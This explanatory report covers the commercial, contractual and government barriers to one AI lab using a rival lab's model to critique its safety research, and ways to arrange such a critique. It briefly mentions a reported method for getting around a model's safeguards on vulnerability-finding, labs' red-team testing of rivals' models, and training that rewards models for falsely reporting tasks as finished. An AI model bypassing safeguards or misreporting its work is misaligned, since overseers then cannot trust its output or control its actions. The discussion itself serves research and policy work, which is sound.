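# Using a rival lab's AI models to critique safety research: commercial, confidentiality and security barriers, and ways to arrange it

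## What cross-lab model critique is and what it requires

Cross-lab model critique means using one company's AI model to look for errors in another company's safety research. The companies, known in the field as labs, are the few that train the most capable models, including Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Safety research covers questions such as whether a model behaves as its makers intend, whether someone could use it to do serious harm, and whether the tests for either problem work.

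Journals send papers to outside reviewers and companies hire outside auditors because people are poor judges of their own work. Cross-lab model critique applies the same idea to AI labs, where models now do a large part of the research and another model from the same lab often checks it. If the two models tend to make the same mistakes, the check is less reliable than it appears.

### Weights, APIs and model families

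A language model takes in text and produces text, and many models can also run commands on a computer. A model's behavior depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without asking or paying anyone, so labs guard them closely.

Most customers have no access to a model's weights and use it through an API, an interface for sending text to the provider's computers and getting text back. The provider sets the price, can keep a record of what customers send, and can close an account. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text usually somewhat shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Some developers publish the weights instead. Anyone with enough hardware can then run such an open-weight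 model without the developer learning what they put into it.

A model family is the set of models from one developer that share much of their training data, methods and ancestry. Product names are a bad guide to how different two models are. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, for instance, are the same underlying model, so a lab that used Mythos to check Fable's work would be using a model to review its own output. Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic sells it to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos for work in those fields.

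### Testing, using and being criticised by a rival's model

Three activities pass under descriptions like "labs checking each other's work", and success at one is weak evidence about the rest.

**Testing a rival's model.** Researchers at one lab study a rival's model by sending it prompts and recording, for example, how often it helps with a dangerous request or misleads a user. Anthropic and OpenAI did this with each other's models in 2025. The testers have to reveal their test prompts but not their unpublished findings.

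**Using a rival's model as a research tool.** A researcher might have a competitor's model write an analysis script, grade several thousand answers or play a customer in a simulation. The model helps carry out the study but isn't asked to evaluate it.

**Having a rival's model criticise the research** is cross-lab critique proper. The model examines an argument and its evidence and lists alleged errors, such as an experiment that does not support a claim, a script that drops failed runs, or an average that hides eleven bad cases. To do this, it has to see the argument and the material behind it, including code and results, and much of that may be secret.

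Critiquing a lab's research can overlap with testing its models, because a critic that doubts an experiment may need to rerun it on the original lab's model. The distinction still matters, because almost all the documented precedent is for labs testing each other's models. That precedent shows that competitors can cooperate over access to models, but not that they would let a rival's model read their unpublished research.

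### How much of the research models now do

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal, set the year before, of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can complete a clearly specified piece of research given to it by a human, even one that would take a skilled researcher several days. People at the company still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

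According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026. By September, the company was saying that Claude led a good part of the development work as well as writing code, as KSL News reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*.

Safety research is part of this. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses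 and designed every experiment, but humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

These companies are describing their own products, so an outside estimate is useful. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and developers' claims about them, provides one in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to a large amount of internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the findings: capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the speed-up.

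Models from the same family do much of the checking too. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed code change before it is merged, and a Claude judge decides whether a Claude coding session succeeded. Anthropic's retrospective analysis found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Cross-lab critique is meant to answer questions such as whether a GPT or Gemini model would have caught some of the others.

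A model from another lab may catch errors that a lab's own model misses. Two models trained on the same data by the same methods are likely to share false beliefs, gaps in knowledge and preferences for certain arguments, so they will tend to accept the same flawed steps. The benefit of using another lab's model may be limited, though, because labs train on much of the same public text and borrow each other's methods, and a misleading chart can mislead any reader. The experiments so far fit this mixed picture. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found that same-model and other-model reviewers catch partly different planted errors, but could not separate the effect of using a different model from that of using a more capable one. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that mixing model families lowers the correlation between models' errors "but not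 the blind spot".

### Lab A, Lab B and the risk report

Suppose Lab A has a new model and wants to use it widely in its own research. Lab A's existing models have written a 120-page risk report, a document in which a developer argues, with evidence, that a model's risks are acceptably low. The report draws on experiment code and 40,000 transcripts, which record step by step what the new model wrote and did in each test. Lab A's staff have read the report but not the transcripts. At five minutes each, reading them would take one person more than 3,300 hours, or over a year and a half of full-time work. Lab A's own models could read them quickly, but they belong to the same family as the models that wrote the report. Lab A therefore wants a model from its competitor, Lab B, to look for flaws in the report.

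The document is realistic, although the labs are invented. One Anthropic risk report is more than 100 pages long and covers, among other topics, how the company monitors its coding agents and secures its model weights. The public version has an appendix with even the title blacked out.

The dossier is everything Lab A hands over: the report, the code, the data, the transcripts and any access to the new model. With a full dossier, the critic could find the experiment meant to support each claim in the report, check that the code measures what the text describes, and search the transcripts for cases the summary left out. Lab A's researchers would then have to check the critic's objections, since some may be false alarms.

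A critic with only the 120 pages could do much less, as Song's audit shows. Before publishing, Song checked the records of the study's 900 review sessions. Fourteen sessions had crashed, timed out or produced unreadable output, and the scoring had counted each as a review that found no errors. In another batch, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so nobody could confirm that they were a model's unedited output. Song excluded both sets. A polished write-up would not have revealed either problem. Similar problems could occur in a safety evaluation, where counting a crashed test as "no dangerous behaviour" would make a model look safer than it is.

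The closest precedent for this kind of review used an outside organisation instead of a rival's model. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR drew on non-public material for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported that claim. In its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Lab A should hope for both kinds of objection, because a critic can be valuable even when it accepts the conclusion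 and disputes only a step in the argument.

### Four things the review needs

Money is a minor obstacle. If transcripts average 5,000 tokens, all 40,000 transcripts come to 200 million tokens, and reading them once at the Fable 5.2 price would cost about $1,600. Transcripts ten times as long would cost $16,000, excluding the critic's output. The main obstacle is that the review depends on people who are free to refuse.

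| What the review needs | What that means for Lab A | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Lab B's terms, or a special agreement, let a competitor use the model for this | Lab B |
| Continuing access | The same model stays available until the review and any follow-up are over | Lab B, a cloud host that serves the model, or a government |
| Disclosure | The critic gets enough of the dossier to find real faults | Lab A, or a government if some of the material is classified |
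| A safe place to run | The model and the dossier meet on a computer that exposes neither to the wrong people | Lab A, Lab B, a cloud host or a government |

Permission is a problem because Lab A competes with Lab B. A provider's terms may contain a competing-use clause, which forbids customers to use a model to build or train something that competes with the provider. The clause might apply here because Lab A will use the criticism to improve its research, which goes into its models, though criticising a risk report is not obviously a competing use. Lab B's more concrete worry is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. To Lab B, a rival that sends hundreds of millions of tokens and keeps all the answers could look a lot like one that is distilling its model.

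Lab A needs lasting access to the critic because a review takes more than one exchange. Lab A will want to reply to objections, correct the report and submit it again, preferably to the same version of the critic, so that a change in the verdict reflects a change in the report. Lab B or a cloud company that serves the model could withdraw it halfway through, and a government could restrict who may use it.

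Disclosure is the one requirement that Lab A mostly controls, and Lab A may like it least. Anthropic gave METR a great deal of information, including training metrics, benchmark scores for internal models and interviews with staff, according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. It then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative from the version they could publish, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR does not build competing models, and its staff were allowed to see the material, but Lab B is one of the "other AI developers" that the redactions were meant to keep it from.

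Both labs have something to lose when they choose where to run the critic. Sending the dossier to Lab B's API puts Lab A's unpublished research on a competitor's computers, while sending the weights to Lab A gives Lab B's competitor a copy of the model. They could use a cloud company's machines instead, but then both labs have to trust the host, the host has to agree, and a government may have rules about moving the weights across a border. An open-weight critic avoids most of these problems because Lab A can run it on its own computers, where Lab B can neither read the dossier nor switch the model off. However, the licence may still carry conditions, and the published model may not be the one Lab A most wanted to use.

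Lab A can start on permission before it has told anyone what it is planning, because providers publish their standard terms.

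## Checking whether the provider's terms allow it

The standard terms of Anthropic and OpenAI probably let Lab A use their models to criticise a risk report, but clearly forbid it to train a competing general-purpose model on the criticism. If the critic finds a flaw in how Lab A trains its models, Lab A will want to change the training, and the terms don't settle whether it may. Lab A should therefore get Lab B's written permission for such changes before the review starts.

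### What each provider forbids

Businesses that use Claude through the API accept Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. Section D.4 forbids them from using Claude to build a competing product or service, from reverse engineering or duplicating Claude, and from helping anyone else do any of these things. The terms date from June 17, 2025, and ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, found the same version in place on October 21, 2026.

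The same customers also accept Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which is stricter about training. They may not train any AI model on Claude's outputs without prior authorization, whether or not that model competes with Claude. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas. It also applies to customers who reach Claude through a cloud company, so Lab A could not avoid it by buying access that way. The policy does not exclude AI companies as such, since Anthropic writes that it does not categorically prohibit use by any industry or line of business.

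OpenAI's clause is narrower because it restricts how customers use the outputs, not why they want access. The May 2025 version of its services agreement forbids customers to use outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services, with two exceptions. Customers may fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its services, and they may build models that mainly sort or classify data, provided they don't distribute or sell them. A newer agreement took effect on January 1, 2026 (ConductAtlas, 2026), so Lab A should check the clause against the current text.

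In 2025, Google's additional terms for the Gemini API barred customers from using the service to develop models that compete with it. This wording is broader than OpenAI's, which covers only the use of outputs. xAI, which makes Grok, had a similar ban in its terms. It can be hard to work out which of Google's rules apply. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of five providers as of November 2025 and found Google's the most scattered, perhaps because Google has so many products.

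Lab A's researchers should not use personal Claude accounts for the review, because the contract for those accounts is worse than the one Lab A has for the API. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since October 8 of that year, list developing or training any AI model as an example of competing with Anthropic, and they forbid most automated use.

| Terms | Building a competing product | Training or developing models | Helping someone else |
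|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, commercial | Forbidden | Forbidden if the model competes | Forbidden |
| Anthropic, Usage Policy | No general ban | No training on outputs without authorization | No specific ban for training |
| Anthropic, consumer | Forbidden | Forbidden, with "any" model given as an example | Forbidden |
| OpenAI, business | No general ban | No using outputs to develop competing models, with two exceptions | Customers must not let their own users do it |

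### Licences for open-weight models

An open-weight model comes with a licence instead of a service contract, and the licences for some well-known models have no competing-use clause. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released R1 in January 2025 under the permissive MIT licence and expressly allowed distillation. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, which is also permissive. Lab A could therefore use a gpt-oss model as its critic without accepting the competing-use clause in the terms of OpenAI's paid service, although the critic would be much weaker than OpenAI's best model.

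Developers can change the licence from one release to the next, as Meta did with its Llama models. The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbade using the models' outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but required anyone who distributed a model trained on the outputs to start its name with "Llama". Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users still needed a separate licence from Meta, which matters if Lab A belongs to one of the largest technology companies.

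### Reading Anthropic's clause closely

Suppose Lab B is Anthropic. Section D.4 of its terms begins by forbidding a customer to "access the Services to build a competing product or service". This restriction depends on why Lab A wants access, and Lab A wants to find mistakes in a risk report, which is not a product.

The clause covers attempts as well as successes. Training a competing model is only an example of what it forbids, because another section provides that the word "including" is not limiting. If Lab A had Claude debug the training code for its next chatbot, that could count as building a competing product even though none of Claude's output became training data.

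ConductAtlas' *Use Restrictions and Competing Products* points out that the terms don't define a competing product or service. A chatbot that Lab A sells to the public obviously competes with Claude, but it's less clear whether a model that Lab A uses only for its own research does. Courts often read an ambiguous standard contract against the company that wrote it, but Lab A can't count on that here because, under the terms, neither side counts as the drafter.

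The next words, "except as expressly approved by Anthropic", follow a mention of reselling, so a lawyer could argue that they apply only to reselling. Anthropic evidently reads them more broadly. Its help article *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* states that customers may not train or develop AI models with its services without its written permission, which implies that it can give permission. Neither document names who at Anthropic may approve an exception. An informal email from someone on its research staff might count as express approval, but Lab A would be unwise to rely on it.

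The last part of the clause forbids a customer to support a third party's attempt at any of the restricted conduct. This matters if an evaluator such as METR holds the Claude account and sends the findings to Lab A, because Lab A is building a rival model even though the evaluator isn't. If reviewing the report is permissible for Lab A, so is helping with the review, because this part only forbids support for restricted conduct. A problem arises if Lab A later trains on the findings, because the evaluator would have supplied the material and the clause has no express exception for a customer that didn't know what the third party would do. An evaluator should get a written promise from Lab A about how it will use the findings, and preferably Anthropic's approval as well.

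### Four uses of the critic

How the clauses apply depends more on what Lab A does with the results than on the review itself. The table gives the most natural reading of the two companies' terms for four uses.

| What Lab A does | Under Anthropic's terms | Under OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Has the critic review one risk report and corrects the report | Probably allowed | Clearly allowed |
| Changes a training method because of a criticism | Unclear | Unclear |
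| Trains a general-purpose model on the critiques | Clearly barred without permission | Clearly barred |
| Compares the critic with its own model on a benchmark | Probably allowed | Clearly allowed |

**A one-off critique** is easy to justify under OpenAI's clause, because correcting a document is not developing a model. The one argument against it under Anthropic's clause is that if Lab A can't release its new model until the report is finished, finishing the report is a step towards a competing product. That argument seems weak, because it would also forbid a rival from using Claude to proofread a press release for the launch.

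**Changing a training method** is the hard case. Suppose the critic's output shows that Lab A's training rewards the model more for reporting that a task is finished than for reporting that it failed, and Lab A corrects the reward. The critic's words never enter the training data, but the next model will behave differently because of them. OpenAI forbids using outputs to "develop" competing models. That word is broader than "train" and, read literally, covers this case. So does "train or develop" in Anthropic's help article.

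The argument against the literal reading is that it is too broad. Under it, an engineer at Lab A who asked GPT to explain an error message while working on a new model would also be in breach. The prohibited uses that Anthropic lists in the article are narrower than the article's opening sentence: building general-purpose chatbots, building models for open-ended text generation, using outputs as training targets, and reverse engineering training methods. The permitted uses include improving internal workflows. Someone at Lab A could fairly conclude that acting on a criticism is allowed, and someone at Lab B could fairly disagree.

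Lab A can't avoid the problem by planning only a one-off critique, because it won't know until the critic has finished whether it needs to change its training in response. The more serious the flaw, the more likely a change will be needed. Promising not to change the training, whatever the critic found, would defeat the purpose of the review.

**Training on the critiques** is the use the clauses are meant to restrict. This includes using the critic's verdicts as rewards to train Lab A's model to produce work the critic approves of. OpenAI's exception does allow Lab A to train a small classifier, such as one that flags suspicious transcripts for a human to read, if Lab A keeps the classifier to itself. Anthropic's position is unclear, because its help article allows customers to train specialised classifiers and anomaly detectors on Claude's outputs, while its Usage Policy requires authorization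 for training any AI model on them. The policy is part of the contract and the article only explains it, so the safe course is to ask Anthropic.

In **a benchmark comparison**, Lab A might give its own model and Lab B's the same reports with planted errors and count how many errors each finds. Neither company mentions benchmarking in its list of restrictions, and labs routinely publish rivals' scores beside their own. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025, it said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Whether the terms allow the comparison would be in doubt only if Lab A used the results to decide what to train its own model on, which is the second use described above.

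A dossier that passes the competing-use test can still break other rules. A risk report may draw on tests of whether the model would help someone make a weapon, and the transcripts will contain the requests. Anthropic forbids customers to bypass its safeguards or instruct Claude to produce harmful outputs without prior authorization. Asking Claude to judge such a transcript is different from asking it to answer the request, but an automatic filter may not distinguish the two. Anthropic states that being blocked is not by itself evidence of a violation. OpenAI forbids customers to submit material that would need a government licence for export, which could exclude some technical results from the dossier.

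### Distillation and the case for the clauses

The clauses are mainly a defence against distillation, which costs a rival far less than training a leading model from scratch. In the help article, Anthropic describes distillation as customers using its investment to build direct competitors. It also objects on safety grounds, because a model trained on Claude's outputs may lack Claude's safeguards and Anthropic can't see how anyone uses that model.

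In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek. In some of these, Claude graded answers against a rubric so that the grades could serve as rewards in training. The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil OpenAI's models.

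Grading is close to what a critic does. If Lab B's model reads 40,000 transcripts and explains its verdict on each, Lab A gets 40,000 worked examples of expert judgement that it could use to train its own reviewer. The total is more than a quarter of the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. Lab B cannot tell from the traffic whether Lab A plans to use them this way. Lab A can make the review look less like distillation, and be less useful for it, by asking for a list of alleged errors with references to the transcripts instead of an explained verdict on each transcript.

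The objection to the clauses is that they also restrict work that copies nothing. Neither of Anthropic's safety reasons applies to a critique of a risk report. Correcting a miscalculated average removes no safeguards and may lead to a safer model. Uncertainty about the terms is a separate problem. Davidson and colleagues argue that vague terms leave researchers guessing at what the company meant, and they worry that the restrictions will hold back knowledge about the models' effects. A large lab's lawyers can help it interpret the terms, but they will often refuse to approve an unusual project under an unclear contract.

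The clauses are as broad as the objection says, but a general exemption for "safety research" would not be a good remedy. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably counts as safety research, but it also makes the model a better product, and Lab B could not easily check a customer's motives. A more workable exemption would depend on how the customer uses the outputs. The customer could act on the findings in any way it liked but could not train a model on the text. That would give Lab A what it needs from a review while withholding most of what a distiller wants.

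### Whether a provider could enforce the clauses

The legal scholars Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson doubt that providers could enforce many of these restrictions in court. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, first circulated in late 2024, they argue that a company normally licenses something it owns, and that copyright probably doesn't protect most model outputs or weights. The provider must then rely on contract law, but in the United States, federal copyright law can override a contract claim that amounts to copyright under another name, and recent court decisions have made this more likely. Lemley and Henderson expect bans on competition to be even harder to enforce than bans on harmful uses. When they wrote, they knew of no model developer that had sought damages or a court order under such terms, and the only enforcement they had found was suspended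 accounts.

The contracts also limit what a provider could win in damages. Anthropic's terms cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, except for the duty to cover certain claims by outsiders. If Lab A's only purchase from Anthropic were one reading of the transcripts, the cap would be about $1,600. OpenAI has a similar cap but lifts it for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. A customer that breaks OpenAI's list of restrictions also loses its usual protection against claims for lost profits. Both companies can still ask for an order to stop the conduct.

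None of this helps Lab A much, because a provider can suspend an account without going to court. Anthropic may suspend all of a customer's access, not only the disputed project, if it "reasonably believes" that the customer is breaking section D.4, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. If Lab A's engineers also use Claude for everyday work, a dispute over one review could disrupt that work too. Anthropic may also ask Lab A how it is using the service, so Lab A can't rely on keeping the project quiet. Even a weak clause deters a lab that would have to challenge it in public, against a competitor, over a safety report.

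Both companies assign ownership of the outputs to the customer, but the customer is still bound by the terms on how to use them. Anthropic also makes the assignment conditional on the customer's compliance with its terms.

### Safe harbours for research

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed two safe harbours, or promises not to punish people who follow certain rules, for independent researchers who look for dangerous behaviour in AI models. Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed its rules for disclosing problems. That promise is of little use to researchers who have lost access to the model, so the technical safe harbour would protect them from losing their accounts. Developers could, for example, let a university or another trusted body decide who gets protected access, or give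 suspended researchers a fair appeal.

Anthropic has since made some allowances for research. Its November 2026 policy expressly allows security research on systems that the researcher owns or is authorised to test, and work within an authorised bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws. Researchers in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for access with adjusted safeguards. Testers may try to get harmful outputs from Claude if Anthropic authorises it beforehand. These allowances help, but tests of Claude itself still depend on Anthropic's agreement, and an independent safe harbour was meant to reduce that dependence. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement forbids bypassing safety measures, and that clause has no exception for research.

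Even a full safe harbour of the kind Longpre and colleagues proposed would not obviously cover Lab A. They wanted to protect people who test a provider's model, but Lab A is a competitor rather than an academic, and it wants to use the model to test something else. Lab B could adapt the idea by publishing a standing promise that any lab may use its models to criticise safety research and act on the findings, as long as it doesn't train on the outputs. Then neither Lab A nor a small research group with no lawyers or contacts at Lab B would have to negotiate.

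### What a written permission should say

Until a provider makes such a promise, Lab A needs an agreement of its own. The central part can be short. It might read:

> Lab B approves Lab A's use of the named models to find errors in Lab A's safety research. Lab A may use the findings to correct that research and to change how it trains, tests and monitors its models. Lab A will not use the named models' outputs as training data or as a reward signal. This approval overrides Lab B's standard terms and policies to the extent stated here.

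The second sentence matters most because it settles the case that the standard terms leave unclear. The third gives Lab B the protection it has the most reason to insist on. If Lab A wants to train an internal classifier on the findings, the agreement should list that use as an exception.

The agreement should also cover everyone who will handle the work. If an evaluator runs the critic, Lab B should name the evaluator and approve its role, so that the ban on supporting third parties doesn't apply to it. If the transcripts contain weapons questions or attempts to get past a model's safeguards, Lab B should authorise the critic to read them and name someone who can deal with blocked requests. That person can also respond if a few hundred million tokens of traffic from a competitor sets off an automated alarm.

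Lab A will probably want to say publicly that an outside model reviewed its report. OpenAI's agreement forbids either side from making public statements about their relationship without written permission, so Lab A needs permission for this too. It should also ask for the right to publish criticisms that embarrass either company. Otherwise Lab B could object to releasing a review in which its model missed something obvious.

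Lab A should get any permission in a signed document. Apart from updates Anthropic makes itself, changes to its standard terms take effect only if both sides sign them. Anthropic also doesn't give up a right by failing to enforce it, so months of using Claude without objection would not amount to permission. With OpenAI, the permission should go in a signed order form, the document that records the purchase. The order form overrides the agreement and the policies wherever they conflict, and later changes to OpenAI's terms generally don't apply to it. Lab A's own purchase order would not work, because OpenAI's agreement voids any terms in it. With either provider, the permission should include a term that keeps it in force through updates to the standard terms for as long as the review lasts.

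Lab B may want something in return, such as the same right to use Lab A's models, and a deal between competitors can raise competition law questions. Permission also doesn't oblige Lab B to keep the model available. Anthropic's standard terms, for example, let it end a contract for any reason with 30 days' notice.

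## Preparing for access to be withdrawn or restricted

Lab A should plan for the possibility that it may lose access to the critic halfway through the review. In six cases between June 2025 and August 2026, an AI company or the US government cut off or restricted access to a leading model. Customers had anything from no warning to 76 days' notice. A better contract could have helped in some of these cases, but no contract could have kept a model available after the government ordered its provider to withdraw it.

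### Anthropic's cutoff of OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's staff were using Claude while the company prepared to release GPT-5. Wired first reported this on August 1. According to The Decoder's summary of Wired's report, *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools through the API and was systematically comparing it with its own models. The tests covered coding, creative writing, and responses to requests involving child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation.

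Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude under its competing-use clause. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, told Wired it was no surprise that OpenAI's technical staff used Anthropic's coding tools, but that this was "a direct violation of our terms of service". Hannah Wong of OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety was "industry standard". She called the decision disappointing and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

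Nulty objected to OpenAI's engineers using Claude as a coding tool, while Wong defended using it for comparison tests. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* later described the benchmarking and safety tests as the violation, but Nulty's published words don't support that. If Anthropic objected only to the coding, an account that Lab A uses solely for reviewing safety research should be fairly secure. If it also objected to the tests, a competitor can lose access for doing work that most people would call safety evaluation.

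### The exception for safety evaluations

Anthropic also said it would keep API access open "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations". Crouse reports this as a promise to OpenAI, but The Decoder notes that Anthropic did not clarify whether OpenAI would still qualify. Anthropic does not appear to have published anything since then that defines who may use the exception or what counts as a safety evaluation.

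OpenAI kept benchmarking Claude after the cutoff. In September 2025 it published GDPval, a test of how well models do professional work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat human experts on nearly half the tasks. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 after the cutoff, so OpenAI must have found some way to get answers from it. OpenAI may have used the exception, or it may have gone through a cloud company or a contractor.

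Anthropic also appears to have treated OpenAI's safety researchers differently from its product staff. *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that the two companies tested each other's models in a joint exercise shortly before Anthropic revoked another OpenAI team's access. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the two events were unrelated. According to a report carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Anthropic safety researcher Nicholas Carlini wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to have access to Claude in future, though this was not company policy.

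Even a broad version of the exception might not cover cross-lab critique. OpenAI was measuring Claude, both in the tests before the cutoff and in GDPval, whereas Lab A would use Claude to examine a report about a different model. The term "safety evaluations" could refer to either use. A statement to a magazine also gives Lab A less protection than a contract term, so Lab A should ask for the review to be named in its agreement.

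### Customers that lost access because of a competitor

A customer can lose access without breaking any rule. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off nearly all the Claude 3.x capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, a start-up that makes a coding tool, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the start-up for $3 billion. According to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), Windsurf had less than a week's notice and had been willing to keep paying.

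Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of reports that OpenAI would acquire Windsurf. He thought it would be "odd" for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also cited a shortage of computing power. OpenAI never bought Windsurf, which merged with Cognition instead. Windsurf's paying users had direct access to a newer Claude model by July 16.

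In January 2026, xAI staff lost access to the Claude models they had been using through the coding tool Cursor. They found out when the models stopped responding. xAI co-founder Tony Wu told them in a memo that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against "all its major competitors". Wu expected the loss to reduce productivity and to push xAI to build its own coding models. VentureBeat and Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI's access to its models for coding* both rely on the journalist Kylie Robison for the memo. The cutoff seems well supported, but the claim about a general policy is third-hand, since Wu was repeating what Cursor had said about Anthropic.

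Cursor then had the same problem with OpenAI. SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker in August 2026, as Shah and Kalia (2026) reported for Reuters. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), published on August 28, proposed to stop supplying its models on November 12. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership and allowed at most 76 days' notice. OpenAI also refused to supply any new models in the meantime.

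OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because X had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought X, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. It did not accuse Cursor of breaking them. IDC (2026), a market research firm, argues that the decision also strengthens OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex, by removing a leading alternative.

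*The State of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic instead promised more computing power to support Claude inside Cursor. One possible reason is that Anthropic and SpaceX need each other. IDC describes their relationship as an alliance shaped partly by computing power. The Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026) quotes Musk as writing of Anthropic in July 2026, "I would never cut them off in a way that hurt them badly". This dependence gives each company a reason to keep supplying the other, but it also means that Lab A could lose its critic if Lab B quarrels with the owner of the computers it runs on.

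### Security limits and government orders

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, it received a US export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

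The software developer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening. Fable 5 answered at 9:57 p.m. Eastern, and the next attempt, at 9:59, returned an error recommending the older Claude Opus 4.8. Sessions already under way also ended with an error, according to 9to5Mac, so a critic partway through Lab A's transcripts would have been cut off.

Customers could hardly have predicted the suspension. The directive came after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) notes that the government's letter gave no specific details, and argues that other public models could find the same flaws. The Washington Examiner instead attributes the government's concern to reports that suspected Chinese hackers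 had gained access to Mythos.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls (Baran, 2026).

Fable 5 also came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which Anthropic added to block the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead, and the user receives a notice. Lab A would ask its critic to look for faults in experiment code, so a weaker model might do part of the review.

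The next model affected was OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the White House asked OpenAI to launch only to a few approved partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) describes this as the first such request before a release. About 20 organisations got the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, on June 26, according to The Next Web (2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent the government the names of prospective customers and received feedback. The public launch was set for July 9.

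Whether the government could have refused is disputed. A White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies decide when to release. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan call the arrangement an informal licensing system, with no published criteria and no appeal for a lab left off the list.

Government action can also affect only some customers. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its models on government contracts (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic challenged the decision in court. If Lab A's report concerned a model it was building for the military, the Pentagon's decision alone could have ruled out Claude as the critic.

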